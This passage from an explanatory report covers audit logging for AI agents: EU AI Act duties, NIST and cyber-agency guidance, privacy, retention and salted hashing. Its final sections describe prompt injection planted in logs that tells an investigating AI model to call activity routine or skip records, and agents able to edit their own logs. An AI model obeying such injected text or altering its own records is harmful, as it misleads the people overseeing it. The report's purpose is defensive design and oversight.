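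These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

The articles also leave out much of what an inquiry needs. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields a log must contain. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the results. None of the three articles requires that the system be unable to alter its own log, so a hiring agent whose harness writes an editable text file could arguably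 comply.

| Source | Does it require logs? | Does it protect them from the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Yes, automatic recording | Not explicitly |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Yes, kept for at least six months in most cases | Not explicitly |
| NIST controls AU-9 and AC-5 | They protect the logs an organisation keeps | Yes, if the organisation treats acting and recording as separate duties |
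| Guidance from the six cyber agencies | Yes, comprehensive logs | Yes, no write access |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Yes, through its auditability principle | Not in its executive summary |

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting of AI developers, governments and researchers. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific document rather than a policy one, and it isn't binding. A companion report on agents lists auditability among ten principles for managing their risks, with traceable identity as a separate principle. Separating them makes sense, because a company can log every action and still not know which agent took it.

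The six agencies give the clearest instruction to keep agents away from their logs, but their guidance is voluntary. An organisation can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract, along with the six fields and a deadline for reporting incidents.

### Privacy and the length of time to keep logs

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute will contain personal data. If an agent handles customers' mail, a full record of what it read is a second copy of that mail. The agencies warn that a system holding prompts, company data and access keys together attracts attackers, and a full log contains much the same material.

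Under data protection law, organisations are generally expected to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. Article 19 of the AI Act allows such law to change its six-month minimum for keeping logs. But the Anthropic incident shows the danger of deleting everything early. Staff found the January run in August, more than six months later, and a company that kept its transcripts for only the minimum period would already have deleted them.

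Storing the six fields separately from the full text of what the agent read and wrote can reduce the conflict. The company in the payment example could keep the fields for several years, with a staff number in place of Dana's name, and delete the text of the invoice and messages after a year. If staff suspected an incident, they would pause deletion of the records involved.

The log can keep a hash of each deleted text, so that anyone who still has a copy can prove it is genuine. If the text is short, someone may be able to work it out from the hash. For example, there are only a billion possible nine-digit account numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the match. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random value to each text before hashing it, and destroying that value when it deletes the text.

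Access should also be limited. Most staff who monitor agents can work from the fields alone, so opening the full text should require a stated reason and a second person's approval. The system should also log who read what.

Another approach is to check the text without keeping it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This may suit a customer that doesn't want its supplier to hold its data. But the monitor catches only what it can detect at the time, and nobody can search the text later for what it missed unless the customer keeps its own protected log.

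### When an AI system reads the log

Using AI to read logs creates another privacy problem, because the text may go to the company that runs the model. Hugging Face first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

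An AI that reads logs is also vulnerable to prompt injection. If a web page hijacked an agent, a thorough log will contain the text of that page, and the model that reads the log will process the same instructions. An attacker could also write instructions telling the investigator's model to describe the activity as routine. Protecting the log from changes doesn't prevent this, because the recorder stored the hostile text accurately.

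The AI that reads the log should run in its own sandbox, with a copy of the log and no way to send messages or change anything. A successful prompt injection in the log can then distort the AI's report but can't do further damage. To catch distortions, ordinary software should search the log's fixed fields before the AI reads them, looking for set patterns such as payments with no authorisation, and send any matches straight to a person. The AI should cite the record behind each conclusion so that people can check it. People should also check a random sample of the records the AI dismissed, because if it obeys an injected instruction to ignore a record, its report will contain no conclusion about that record to check.
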